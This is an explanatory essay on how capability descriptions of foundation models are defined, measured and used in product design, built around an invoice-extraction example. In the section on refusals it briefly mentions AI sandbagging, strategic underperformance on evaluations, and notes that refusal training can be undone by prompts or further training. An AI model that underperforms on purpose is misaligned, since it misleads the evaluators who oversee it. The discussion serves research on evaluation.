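# Capability descriptions of foundation models and how they hold up when models are updated

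## What is a capability description, and who relies on it?

A capability description is any statement that other people rely on to know what an AI model can or cannot do. It may be a test score, a sentence in the document that a provider publishes with a model, an entry in a list that designers use for ideas, or a warning that a model misreads rotated pages. Product teams use these statements to choose models and plan features, but providers replace the models every few months and sometimes every few weeks.

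These descriptions are needed because of how companies now build AI. The makers of a spam filter know its one task when they train it. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers use as the base for many different products. Its users set the task afterwards, often just by writing an instruction. For example, researchers trained conventional classifiers on a collection of synthetic Spanish electricity invoices. The best one reached a precision (the share of its answers that were right) of 91.86% on layouts it had seen in training and 67.20% on new ones. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) gave invoices from the same collection to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, without training it for the task. With three worked examples in the instructions, it scored 97.61% on F1,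 which combines precision with the share of the wanted values that a system finds.

Nobody at Google had to decide in advance that the model would read electricity bills, so nobody could learn from its design how well it would read them. Someone had to test it and record the result. That result depends on the prompt. Gómez and Sánchez measured a gap of more than 19 percentage points between a bare instruction and the best set of examples with the same model.

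Three terms help distinguish such cases. A capability is something a model can reliably do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so by default. Behaviour is what a model or product does when given an input. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or training to bring out what a model can do. A tester who had stopped at the bare instruction would have described the behaviour correctly but greatly underestimated the capability.

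### The main forms

The best-known form of capability description is the benchmark score, which people use to compare models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its most capable generally available model, has a table of such scores, including 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. Anthropic notes beside or below the score that the model had tools, ran at its highest effort setting, and had its safeguards on. The scoring rule can also affect which model ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a rubric, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo scale, which ranks models by head-to-head comparison. The table has no separate row for document extraction.

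Other descriptions are in prose. In a model card, a provider publishes a model's evaluations, intended uses and limits; a system card covers a model together with its safeguards. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card from September, describes the model as well suited to "general-purpose, production-ready agents" and gives software engineering, agent tasks and complex knowledge workflows as examples. This is more a recommendation than a measurement, and readers cannot derive a failure rate from it.

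Designers have also made their own lists, usually of what AI in general can do. In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023) collected 40 AI features that were already common in commercial products and broke them down into the abilities each requires. They ended with eight verbs: estimate, forecast, compare, detect, identify, discover, generate and act. Number 23 on their list, "Robotic Invoice Processing", consists of five abilities, which include identifying the type of a document in an image, identifying its structure and identifying handwritten words. The list contains no model names or error rates, but if many companies sell a feature, a designer can assume with some confidence that a team can build it.

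A statement of a model's limits is also a capability description. In its guide to image inputs, OpenAI warns developers that the model may do less well with text in non-Latin alphabets such as Japanese or Korean, may misinterpret rotated text, may give only approximate counts of objects, and struggles with precise spatial tasks such as identifying chess positions. The warning refers to "the model", although the guide's tables cover more than a dozen models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-6 Astra. Some of these limits presumably affect the older models more than the newer ones, but the guide gives the same warning for all of them.

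### Who uses them, and for what

Designers and product managers need descriptions earliest, when they decide which features to propose. Yildirim and colleagues began their collection because people in these roles often imagine products that no one can build and overlook simple ones that would help.

Once there is a feature to build, developers choose a model and then its settings. The descriptions they use can be quite narrow. For example, OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* covers one model, and recommends automatic image detail for ordinary extraction from readable pages and the original resolution for dense scans, handwriting or tiny labels.

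*Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the insurer John Hancock, describes one way for buyers to weigh quality against their other requirements. The buyer first rules out any candidate system that misses a quality threshold, takes too long per document or breaks a governance rule, such as a ban on sending data to outside servers. The buyer then picks whichever remaining system costs least over the planned period, counting development, monthly fixed charges such as server rental, and the cost of processing each document. The capability description supplies the quality figure, so if it is too generous, an unfit system can pass the first step and may then be chosen because it is the cheapest.

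Outside evaluators and regulators use capability descriptions to hold suppliers to account. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tester who must judge a fraud-detection model delivered by contractors. The paper uses "capability" in its own sense, to mean a detailed specification of the behaviour people expect of a model, and the tester measures the model's failure rate against that specification. Governments have so far asked for looser descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), a G7 code that Google signed up to commits companies to report publicly their systems' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

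### Between the model and the user

Most descriptions are about a model, but people use a product, and there are several layers between the two. The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some companies publish their weights. For example, anyone can download the model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* and run it on their own server. The strongest models stay on the provider's computers, and developers use them through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers.

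The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings. It includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the product gives the model before the user's input. Gómez and Sánchez used theirs to tell the model that it was a document extraction assistant and had to answer in a fixed format. A commercial harness can have many more steps. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a system that sorts invoices by complexity, converts them to text, detects their language and translates any text that is not in English before a language model picks out the fields.

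Each of these steps can make the result worse. In *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of scanned invoices. It extracted 92.71% of the fields correctly from the images, but only 63.94% when a conversion tool called Docling had first turned the scans into text. A description of the model alone would not have helped predict that drop.

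The access surface is the route by which someone reaches a model, such as an API or a chatbot website. Google DeepMind distributes Gemini 3.8 Flash through six, including the Gemini app, the Gemini API and the AI Mode of its search engine. Small differences between them can matter to a product. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists a file size limit of 50 MB through the API and 7 MB for a direct upload in the web console. Providers can also sell one model under two names. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable and Mythos share a base model, with strict safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

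A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. For example, OpenAI's image guide has a billing rule for the GPT-4.1 mini snapshot dated 14 April 2025. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. A product that calls an alias may therefore get a different model from one day to the next, even if its own code hasn't changed. Developers can avoid this by calling a specific snapshot instead, which is known as pinning.

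### A running example: the invoice reader

Suppose a firm wants to stop typing in its suppliers' invoices by hand. It plans a feature that sends each invoice as a PDF to a foundation model, with a list of the fields it wants (supplier, invoice number, dates, line items, tax, total, bank account). The model would return structured data, which the firm's accounting software would turn into a payment. The team chose this plan because the provider describes the model as able to "extract information from documents".

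Real documentation comes very close to this wording. Google's developer guide *Document understanding* lists "Extract information into structured output formats" among the abilities of "Gemini models". Its practical advice includes turning pages the right way up and avoiding blurry ones. The firm cannot tell from the phrase about extraction what the error rate is, which languages and output format to expect, when the model refuses, what it costs, or which version the phrase was true of.

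The error rate is the most pressing of these, and it takes several numbers to describe. In tests by Berghaus and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.50% of fields right on clean synthetic invoices and 87.46% on scanned receipts. The weakest field on the clean invoices was the international bank account number, where models misread zeros as the letter O, which is a serious error if the number is then used for a payment. A system with a high average score can also make errors in many of the documents it processes. Patel and colleagues tested eleven systems on synthetic bank cheques with only four fields each. GPT-5 had the highest F1 of the commercial systems, 0.928, but got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques. The date was the hardest field for four of the five commercial systems, because the models tended to return every string that looked like a date.

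Document length also matters. Google's guide mentions documents of up to 1,000 pages, but Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, measured an accuracy of 87.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. On the longer documents, commercial models often broke off long lists before the end. These results call for some caution because the researchers work for the vendor of the product that came first in their ranking. But they are consistent with the results of Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), whose unrelated benchmark is also called *ExtractBench*. That team found that the amount of text a model had to write was a bigger obstacle than the amount it had to read. Most supplier invoices are short, but a telephone company's itemised bill may be long.

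Test results come mostly from English text. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,000 financial documents from several countries, 97.9% of them in English. Local conventions can cause as many errors as vocabulary. For example, "1.250" means 1,250 in Germany and 1.25 in Britain. Patel and colleagues trained a small open model on cheques that were all dated 2024, then showed it 400 Indian-style cheques with dates written day first. The model returned the date 06/05/2024 for every cheque.

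The usual output format is JSON, a text format that pairs each value with its field name. A program can check the format, but valid JSON may still contain the wrong values. In one of the five domains that Ferguson and colleagues tested with leading models of late 2025, 90% of the outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed.

Refusals could affect even bookkeeping, because safeguards act on the content of a request and invoices can be for anything. Anthropic's filters flag some questions on biology and cybersecurity in Fable 5.2, and many of these go to less capable models, though API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. When Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran its benchmarks on the earlier Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them scientific questions. The firm would have to test whether an invoice for laboratory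 reagents would set off such a filter.

Cost varies by a factor of three or more among systems of similar quality. Zhang and colleagues paid 8.1 cents a page for their own company's extraction service, which was 95.6% accurate, and 27.8 cents a page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, which was 93.6% accurate. At those rates, a firm with 20,000 pages a month would pay $1,620 a month for the extraction service and $5,560 for Codex.

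Google's phrase also doesn't specify a version, only "Gemini models". *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of all its model cards, dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash to 21 July, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. If the firm had tested 3.5 Flash on its invoices and launched fifteen weeks later, it would have had three successors to choose from, all under the same description, and no test results for any of them.

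## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

Suppose the firm sends a model an invoice with a short instruction and gets back a summary instead of the fields it wanted. It adds three worked examples to the instruction, and the model returns the fields correctly. A researcher who studies the model would probably say that it could extract the fields all along. The engineer responsible for the first version of the product would have good reason to say that it couldn't. They are using "can" in different senses, and both are common in writing about AI.

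### Succeeding if it tried

Philosophers have often explained human abilities with a conditional. On this view, a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) applies the idea to machine learning in its "conditional analysis of model abilities", which holds that a model has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition.

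The word "tried" excludes accidental successes. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the answer will be correct, but it won't be evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin also give the real example of BERT, an early Google language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on simple cues such as shared words. It did worse on sentences where those cues suggested the wrong answer.

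Trying normally implies an intention, and Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at X if the aim of doing X explains the output better than some other aim would. To check this, an evaluator changes a part of the input that matters for X and sees whether the output changes, then changes something irrelevant and sees whether the output stays the same. In the addition example, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

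The same check works for invoices. An evaluator could edit a printed total from €480 to €840 and expect the extracted total to change to match, then change the colour of the logo and expect no difference. A model that returns €804 for the edited total has tried to read it and failed. In this sense, the cheque reader that Patel and colleagues trained was not trying to read the dates, since it gave every cheque the same one.

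Reliability matters because almost any system succeeds sometimes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every piece of text at random, which would occasionally produce a perfect answer to any question. They set no general pass mark because the right one depends on the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines reliability more precisely, using the probability that a model solves a given problem. Below a tiny threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a much higher one it is reliable. The model solves problems in between on some runs but not others, so a firm that pays out money based on the results should count them as failures.

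The remaining ingredient is the background conditions, meaning everything about a test apart from the model and the question. Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and the weights as the model. They treat all else as background, including the wording of the prompt, the system prompt, the method for choosing among likely next words, and any content filters. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If software stays fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model, and a complex enough harness may amount to a new model.

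An evaluator must decide what counts as a correct answer, prepare many questions and run them under several sets of conditions. The evaluator then uses a test chosen in advance to discard outputs that were not attempts. The model has the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. Testing 200 invoices and two edited copies of each with four prompts already takes 2,400 runs.

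It is also much easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that it can, but a claim that it cannot can be refuted by the next prompt somebody thinks of. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an example. Pretrained models are much better than people at guessing the gender of a blog's author, but the usual methods, prompting with weak human labels and the further training in commercial models, did not bring out the full ability.

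### The right prompt, extra training and refusals

According to Harding and Sharadin, a model has a capability even if it succeeds only with the right prompt. Worked examples in a prompt can show the model which task to attempt, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting the right one.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give further reasons why a failure may be weak evidence about a model's underlying competence. Sometimes the test format demands an additional skill. They cite experiments by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. In other cases the model is given too little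 computation. An experimental model called Huginn had to complete a sentence about glow sticks that did not fit into jars. It favoured the wrong noun after a few internal steps and the right one after more steps, with the same weights throughout.

Some failures are due to missing information. In another experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, but they did not tell the model this and asked only which poem was better. Their elicitation method did no better than chance. The firm would get a similar result if it asked for its own cost codes without supplying the list.

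*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts must be clearly above a baseline and stay there when the wording changes slightly. A model that can read invoices with only one prompt in fifty could pass Harding and Sharadin's test and fail this one. Which definition is more useful depends on who writes the prompts. The firm writes its own and needs only one that works, whereas the maker of a chatbot needs a model that works with whatever users type.

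Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned model as a different model because its weights are different, so its success does not directly show that the original had the capability. But if a little training is enough, they take this as indirect evidence that the original already had it, and suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the capability is to elicit. Some experimental work supports this. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that when a model already had a somewhat relevant capability, it was often possible to locate the components in its later layers that seemed to adapt it to the new task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out and "absent" if it takes explicit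 training. The firm can avoid the dispute by asking for test results from the exact model it will run, tuned or not.

A model may also be able to do a task but decline to do it. Developers often train models on human judgements of their answers, partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model try less often, without changing its chance of success when it does try. Their evidence is that the training alters the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts can get round it. A perfect content filter has a similar effect from outside the model. The model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. If a filter blocked the firm's invoice for laboratory reagents, the model would still be able to read it, but the firm would have to type it in. A low score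 may also be deliberate. *AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", for which developers or the AI systems themselves may have incentives.

### Objections to the analysis

Refusals also produce an awkward case. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value here, so they add a requirement that some action be practically available to the model that would typically lead to success if the model tried it. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This handles the case, but it has the drawback of making what a model can do depend partly on what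 it is likely to do.

The test for trying also has limits, and Harding and Sharadin concede several. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, so they suggest examining the model's internal workings in such cases.

The test can also exclude cases that most people would call failures, such as when a model reads only part of an invoice. Suppose a model stops after line 40 of a sixty-line telephone bill. Editing line 55 doesn't change the output, so under the test the model was not trying to read that line, and the evaluator should discard the case. Harding and Sharadin's precautions help somewhat. The evaluator fixes the test in advance and trusts the result less the more outputs the test excludes. But someone who wanted a flattering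 result could still hide many failures among the non-attempts, so a published success rate should come with the number of discarded outputs.

Critics may also ask how far an evaluator can stretch the conditions. Any model can "extract" a total if the prompt already contains the answer. The test for trying rules this out, since editing the invoice would not change the answer. It is harder to decide whether to allow tools. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think that the need to count could explain the worse results. The disagreement is about whether counting is part of the ability being tested.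 Similarly, if the firm wants a model to check whether line items add up to the total, it has to decide whether the ability includes doing the arithmetic without a calculator. In practice, it can state whether the model had one.

A more basic objection comes from linguistics. Linguists usually attribute people's trouble with sentences that have several nested clauses to limited working memory, not to a gap in their knowledge of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and therefore no meaningful distinction between competence and performance like the one in humans. The evidence that Millière and Rathkopf collect partly points the other way. Lampinen found that models matched or beat people on nested sentences once the prompt contained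 a few examples, which made up for the instructions and training that the human subjects had received. Examples are not the same as memory, but the result shows that one fixed model can fail or succeed at grammar depending on its circumstances. Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that it is still disputed whether such successes reflect real understanding or shallow pattern matching, but the firm can process its invoices without settling that question.

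### Capability as a specification

Yang and colleagues base capabilities on what people need a model to do. For a pedestrian detector, a capability might be recognising people in wheelchairs or coping with extreme weather. This resembles a requirement for ordinary software, where a single wrong output is a bug. But people expect a trained model to make occasional mistakes, so Yang and colleagues use a failure rate and treat the specification as a soft lower bound.

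A team can turn a specification into tests by selecting suitable cases from existing data, altering existing cases (for example, making a sunny photograph rainy), generating cases from templates or collecting new ones. The firm's list might include copying bank account numbers exactly, reading dates written with the day first, returning every line of a long invoice, and leaving a field empty if the invoice does not contain that information. Each item would have its own maximum failure rate.

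Yang and colleagues tested the idea on models that judge whether a product review is positive. They trained 100 versions of BERT on reviews of home and kitchen goods, all with similar accuracy on such reviews, then measured how well each did in ten other categories, such as films. Tests of eight specific capabilities, including the handling of negation and comparisons, significantly improved their predictions of accuracy in five of the ten categories. Random subsets of the reviews gave no similar improvement. The tests helped most in the categories least like the training data. The negation test was not informative, because the words "not" and "n't" alone picked out 51.6% of the reviews, so it came close to measuring overall accuracy again. This small experiment covers one kind of task, but it gives some reason to prefer specific tests to one overall score.

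The two senses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same invoice reader. Suppose the firm sends it 1,000 invoices. A filter blocks 20, and the model answers another 40 with a summary. It attempts the remaining 940 and gets 931 completely right. On the conditional analysis, its success rate is 931 out of 940, or 99%, and an evaluator could reasonably say that it can extract the data. But if the specification requires correct data for every invoice, the product fails on 69 out of 1,000, or 6.9%. If the firm had allowed a failure rate of up to 2%, it should reject the product.

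The firm's tests can also miss a failure that an evaluator would find. Suppose all the firm's current suppliers give it 30 days to pay, and the model ignores the printed due date and adds 30 days to the invoice date. The firm's tests show no errors. An evaluator who edits the due date will see that the output stays the same and conclude that the model has not shown that it can read due dates. The firm will discover the problem when it takes on a supplier with 14-day terms, or earlier if someone adds such an invoice to the tests.

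### From yes or no to a curve

Both approaches can still end in a single number that depends on the mix of test cases. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare this to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts. If five of the eight respond, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". The number rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were available.

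They propose to treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. An engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, and an evaluator should likewise measure how a model's chance of success falls as a task becomes more demanding. Arithmetic might become more demanding with more steps, longer numbers or more carrying, and invoices with more line items or a poorer scan. The separate accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured for short and long documents are rough points on a curve of success against difficulty, and the firm learns more from them than it would from an average.

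A common formula for the curve, taken from the theory of educational testing, gives the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a sets how steeply the curve falls. If a is 1 and θ is 2, the model succeeds 73% of the time on a task of difficulty 1 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 3. Researchers often estimate difficulty from how many models fail a task. Voudouris and colleagues object that this is circular and that a model's measured ability then depends on which other models are in the comparison. They want evaluators to rate difficulty from the task itself, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features make most tasks hard for AI.

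Some evidence suggests that predictions of this general kind work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a study in Nature that used "ability profiles" of models to predict their performance on unfamiliar tasks. According to the study, claims about whether AI can reason contradict each other because they rest on tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

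Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies that vary with incentives rather than difficulty. More capability is always better for a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, and a model could miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a band in which success is likely.

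The researchers tested six families of models on four tendencies, including answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. This tendency matters when a model reads due dates from invoices, because an overeager model may invent a missing date and an overcautious one may leave out a date that is faint but legible. Measurements of capabilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because the researchers pushed the models towards each extreme and chose easy questions so that the tendencies would show.

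### What reaches the product

A model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same, and a product depends only on the behaviour. If a provider rewrites a system prompt, tightens a filter or gives the model less time to reason, the weights stay the same, and on Harding and Sharadin's account the capabilities do too. But the model may make different errors on the firm's invoices. Retraining can also make a model attempt a task less often without making it worse at the task. To find out what a model will do in practice, Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend measuring how often it tries a task as well as whether it can succeed.

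This also affects what the firm should test. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box, but the glass and box together are a different object with different properties. They advise evaluators to state exactly which system they are measuring, and always to examine the one that users interact with. For the invoice reader, that system includes the firm's prompt, the PDF conversion, the model with its filters, and the program that reads the answer.

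The last of these can fail on its own. If an updated model starts putting a polite sentence before its JSON, the accounting software may reject every invoice even if every value is correct. A scoring program can also reject correct output because of its format. This happened in the 2023 dispute over GPT-4, when a superficial change in how the model formatted its code looked like a decline in its ability to write it.

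## Should product design begin with a list of what the model can do?

The invoice firm planned a feature around a phrase in a provider's documentation. It could instead have listed what its bookkeepers need before looking at any model, or planned for a model that hasn't been released yet. All three starting points have serious advocates.

Product teams use capability descriptions both to find ideas and to justify commitments, such as promising a feature to a customer or letting software pay bills without review. An exaggerated description does little harm while a team is collecting ideas, because the team can test an idea before building it, but it can do a lot of harm once the firm has signed a contract or sent money to the wrong account. A starting point that works for finding ideas may therefore work badly for justifying commitments.

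### Starting from abilities

The argument for starting from abilities is that people who don't know what AI does well tend to pick the wrong problems. Yildirim and colleagues cite estimates that more than 85% of AI innovation projects fail, and practitioners often blame the choice of problem. A good list of abilities should help designers choose things that a team can build.

The list of eight verbs took four years and several complete restarts. The researchers began with 15 products and features they knew, such as Amazon's Alexa, but whole products combined too many abilities with too much ordinary software. They switched to single features that several companies sell, and searched for common ones in 14 fields, including farming, finance and healthcare. They wrote each ability a feature needs as an action, an inference and a type of data, as in "detect face in image". This produced 209 detailed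 entries, which they grouped in stages under the eight verbs. They left out whatever the software does with the result, such as moving an email to a folder after recognising it as spam.

In a test of the list, ten students of human-computer interaction thought of AI features for two services, a ride-hailing company and a holiday rental company. They saw slides about the eight abilities only before the second task. With the slides, they drew on a wider range of abilities, but their ideas were no better. In both rounds, almost none of the ideas were easy to build, and most would have taken a lot of effort for little benefit. Several students wanted to predict whether a customer would cancel, which is too uncertain to predict from past data. The students with the most AI experience had more practical ideas in both rounds, so they probably knew something that wasn't on the slides.

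The researchers concluded that the slides didn't show how accurate a feature has to be. They then judged the minimum accuracy at which people would find each of their 40 features useful. For 25 of them, "moderate" performance, defined as below 90%, was enough. A voicemail transcript with one wrong word in ten still lets people skim their messages. Only a few features were like cancer detection, which is hard for people and needs near-perfect results. Yet the students had mostly chosen problems where AI would need to be nearly perfect.

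The next test was two workshops with intensive care staff, data scientists and designers. The first workshop started from the clinicians' problems and produced almost no ideas that were easy to build. One of its ideas was to work out the right dose of sedative for a patient on a ventilator, where too little causes pain and too much can cause delirium. The second started with slides about everyday features that are useful despite their errors, such as spam filters and sentence completion in email. A doctor mentioned that Amazon ships goods towards customers before they order. The group then discussed predicting which drugs a ward would need the next day, so the pharmacy could send them in advance. If the prediction was wrong, staff would order the drug as they do now.

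These results support the advice to look for uses where moderate performance is already valuable. A team can build such features with existing models, and their mistakes do little harm. It is less clear that the list itself made the difference. Some participants may have learned from the first workshop, and in the second the facilitators challenged any idea that needed near-perfect accuracy. The researchers also took part in the sessions and helped to judge the ideas. A team might get much of the same benefit without a list by asking how often each proposed feature could be wrong and still be useful.

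The list is a poor basis for a commitment. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that it does not record limitations or potential harms, so the invoice firm cannot use it to judge whether a particular model is good enough.

### What designers need to know about a model

Qian Yang and other design researchers argued in 2020 that AI is unusually hard to design with because its capabilities are so uncertain. *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) summarises their argument as two sources of difficulty. The range of things AI might do is very wide and keeps changing, and its outputs are complex because they are probabilistic and the system may adapt. Subramonyam and others add that AI, unlike wood or steel, has no fixed properties that a designer can learn in advance, because its relevant properties depend on the design.

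The contrast between AI and other materials may be overstated. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* that skilled craftspeople have always worked with materials that surprise them. They think AI responds differently, since it interprets what the designer wants and proposes its own directions. But a carpenter can expect oak to behave much the same from one month to the next, and a designer may not be able to expect that of a model that gets updated.

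Liao and colleagues studied how designers handle this uncertainty. They interviewed 23 people, mostly designers, and gave each a task of about half an hour. The participants had to invent a feature to help users of a microblogging site who were sharing articles without understanding them. The feature had to use a Microsoft model that summarises an article by extracting three sentences. Participants received the model's documentation and 20 example articles with their summaries, and later a guide to designing AI features and a list of possible harms.

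The participants wanted to understand the model for four reasons: to generate ideas and discard the risky ones, to design for cases where it works badly, to explain it to users, and to argue for users' interests within their own teams. Nine made what the researchers call conditional designs. For example, one applied the model only to longer articles and checked the quality of the summaries. To make such decisions, they needed to know what affects the model's performance, and many tried to work this out from the examples. They also asked about things an accuracy score would leave out, such as the typical length of the summaries.

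Only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well. Three of those five were among the six people with the least experience designing for AI. Five of these six had skipped looking at several examples, compared with two of the 17 more experienced participants. The groups are small, but the pattern gives teams reason to be wary of relying on a designer's confidence. The model was also narrow, chosen to keep the task manageable, and a foundation model that accepts almost any request is presumably harder to understand.

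Liao and colleagues conclude that documentation cannot anticipate every use and that designers should be able to try models on their own examples. Designers also need different information as the design develops. The invoice firm, for example, doesn't need to know how accurately the model reads handwritten notes until someone proposes using it to read the delivery driver's remarks.

### Starting from the user's task

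People who favor writing requirements first can object that a list of abilities assumes too much about what the model can do. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that companies, researchers and policymakers routinely debate the fairness or misuse of AI products without checking that the products work. They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and communication failures.

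Their example of overstated capabilities is close to the invoice firm's business. The start-up ScaleFactor attracted investors with AI that could supposedly replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors. The fact that many companies sell a feature is therefore weaker evidence that it is feasible, because people may be doing the work by hand.

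The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service, at its default setting, to compare members of Congress with a database of police photographs, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence level of 95% or 99%, but it had been promoting the service with levels of 80% or 85%. Customers who used those lower levels would have learned little from a description of what the service could do at 99%.

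Raji and colleagues selected cases because something had gone wrong, so their collection cannot show how often AI products fail. Most of the cases also predate today's foundation models. But their first category doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Better models still won't be able to infer criminality from a face, because a face does not contain that information. A team that starts from the task is more likely to notice such a problem, since it has to ask what information the task requires and whether anyone has it.

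Teams can start writing requirements from what must not happen. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. One of them, a data scientist, lists unwanted outcomes and the hazards that could lead to them, turns these into requirements, and links every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. Without this, he said, evaluators get stuck telling colleagues to rebuild a product they have already finished. Designers may find it natural to start with hazards. When Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues asked 18 designers to imagine a new AI tool, the designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing positive value.

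Requirements can also include something no available model can do. One participant in the study by Liao and colleagues joined a project after the product manager had fixed the specifications, mapped out the ideal customer journey, and then learned that the technology could not support all of it. Similarly, clinicians in the first intensive care workshop raised their most difficult decisions, which were the ones where AI was least likely to help.

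People may also not know what they require until they have seen some output. A researcher at an educational company told van der Maden and colleagues that he had built up his criteria by noticing what he liked and disliked in generated text. Requirements also depend on whom a team asks. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), seven experts at the City of Amsterdam rated ten values for choosing language models and put inclusion first. Among 429 surveyed users of the city's internal chatbot, quality and factual accuracy came out well ahead. Discussion among the experts added a requirement missing from the original questionnaire, that a model should admit when it doesn't know something.

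A product still needs a specification, but there are good reasons to keep it short and revise it. Some people at AI companies think long specifications are out of date. Cat Wu, who leads product work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that product managers used to spend six months agreeing on a document before anyone wrote code, and that this has now completely reversed. Her colleague Jess Yan writes in *Product development in the agentic era* that a specification that reads well can fail when someone first tries to build with it. In Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic's first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (2026), Dianne Penn, another Anthropic product lead, describes tests as replacing the traditional requirements document, but a set of test cases with a pass mark still specifies what the product must do.

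### How teams choose a model

Interviews with practitioners suggest that public descriptions help teams shortlist models but rarely determine which one they choose. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product work. All used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it accepted. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. He said that to find the best model for a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task".

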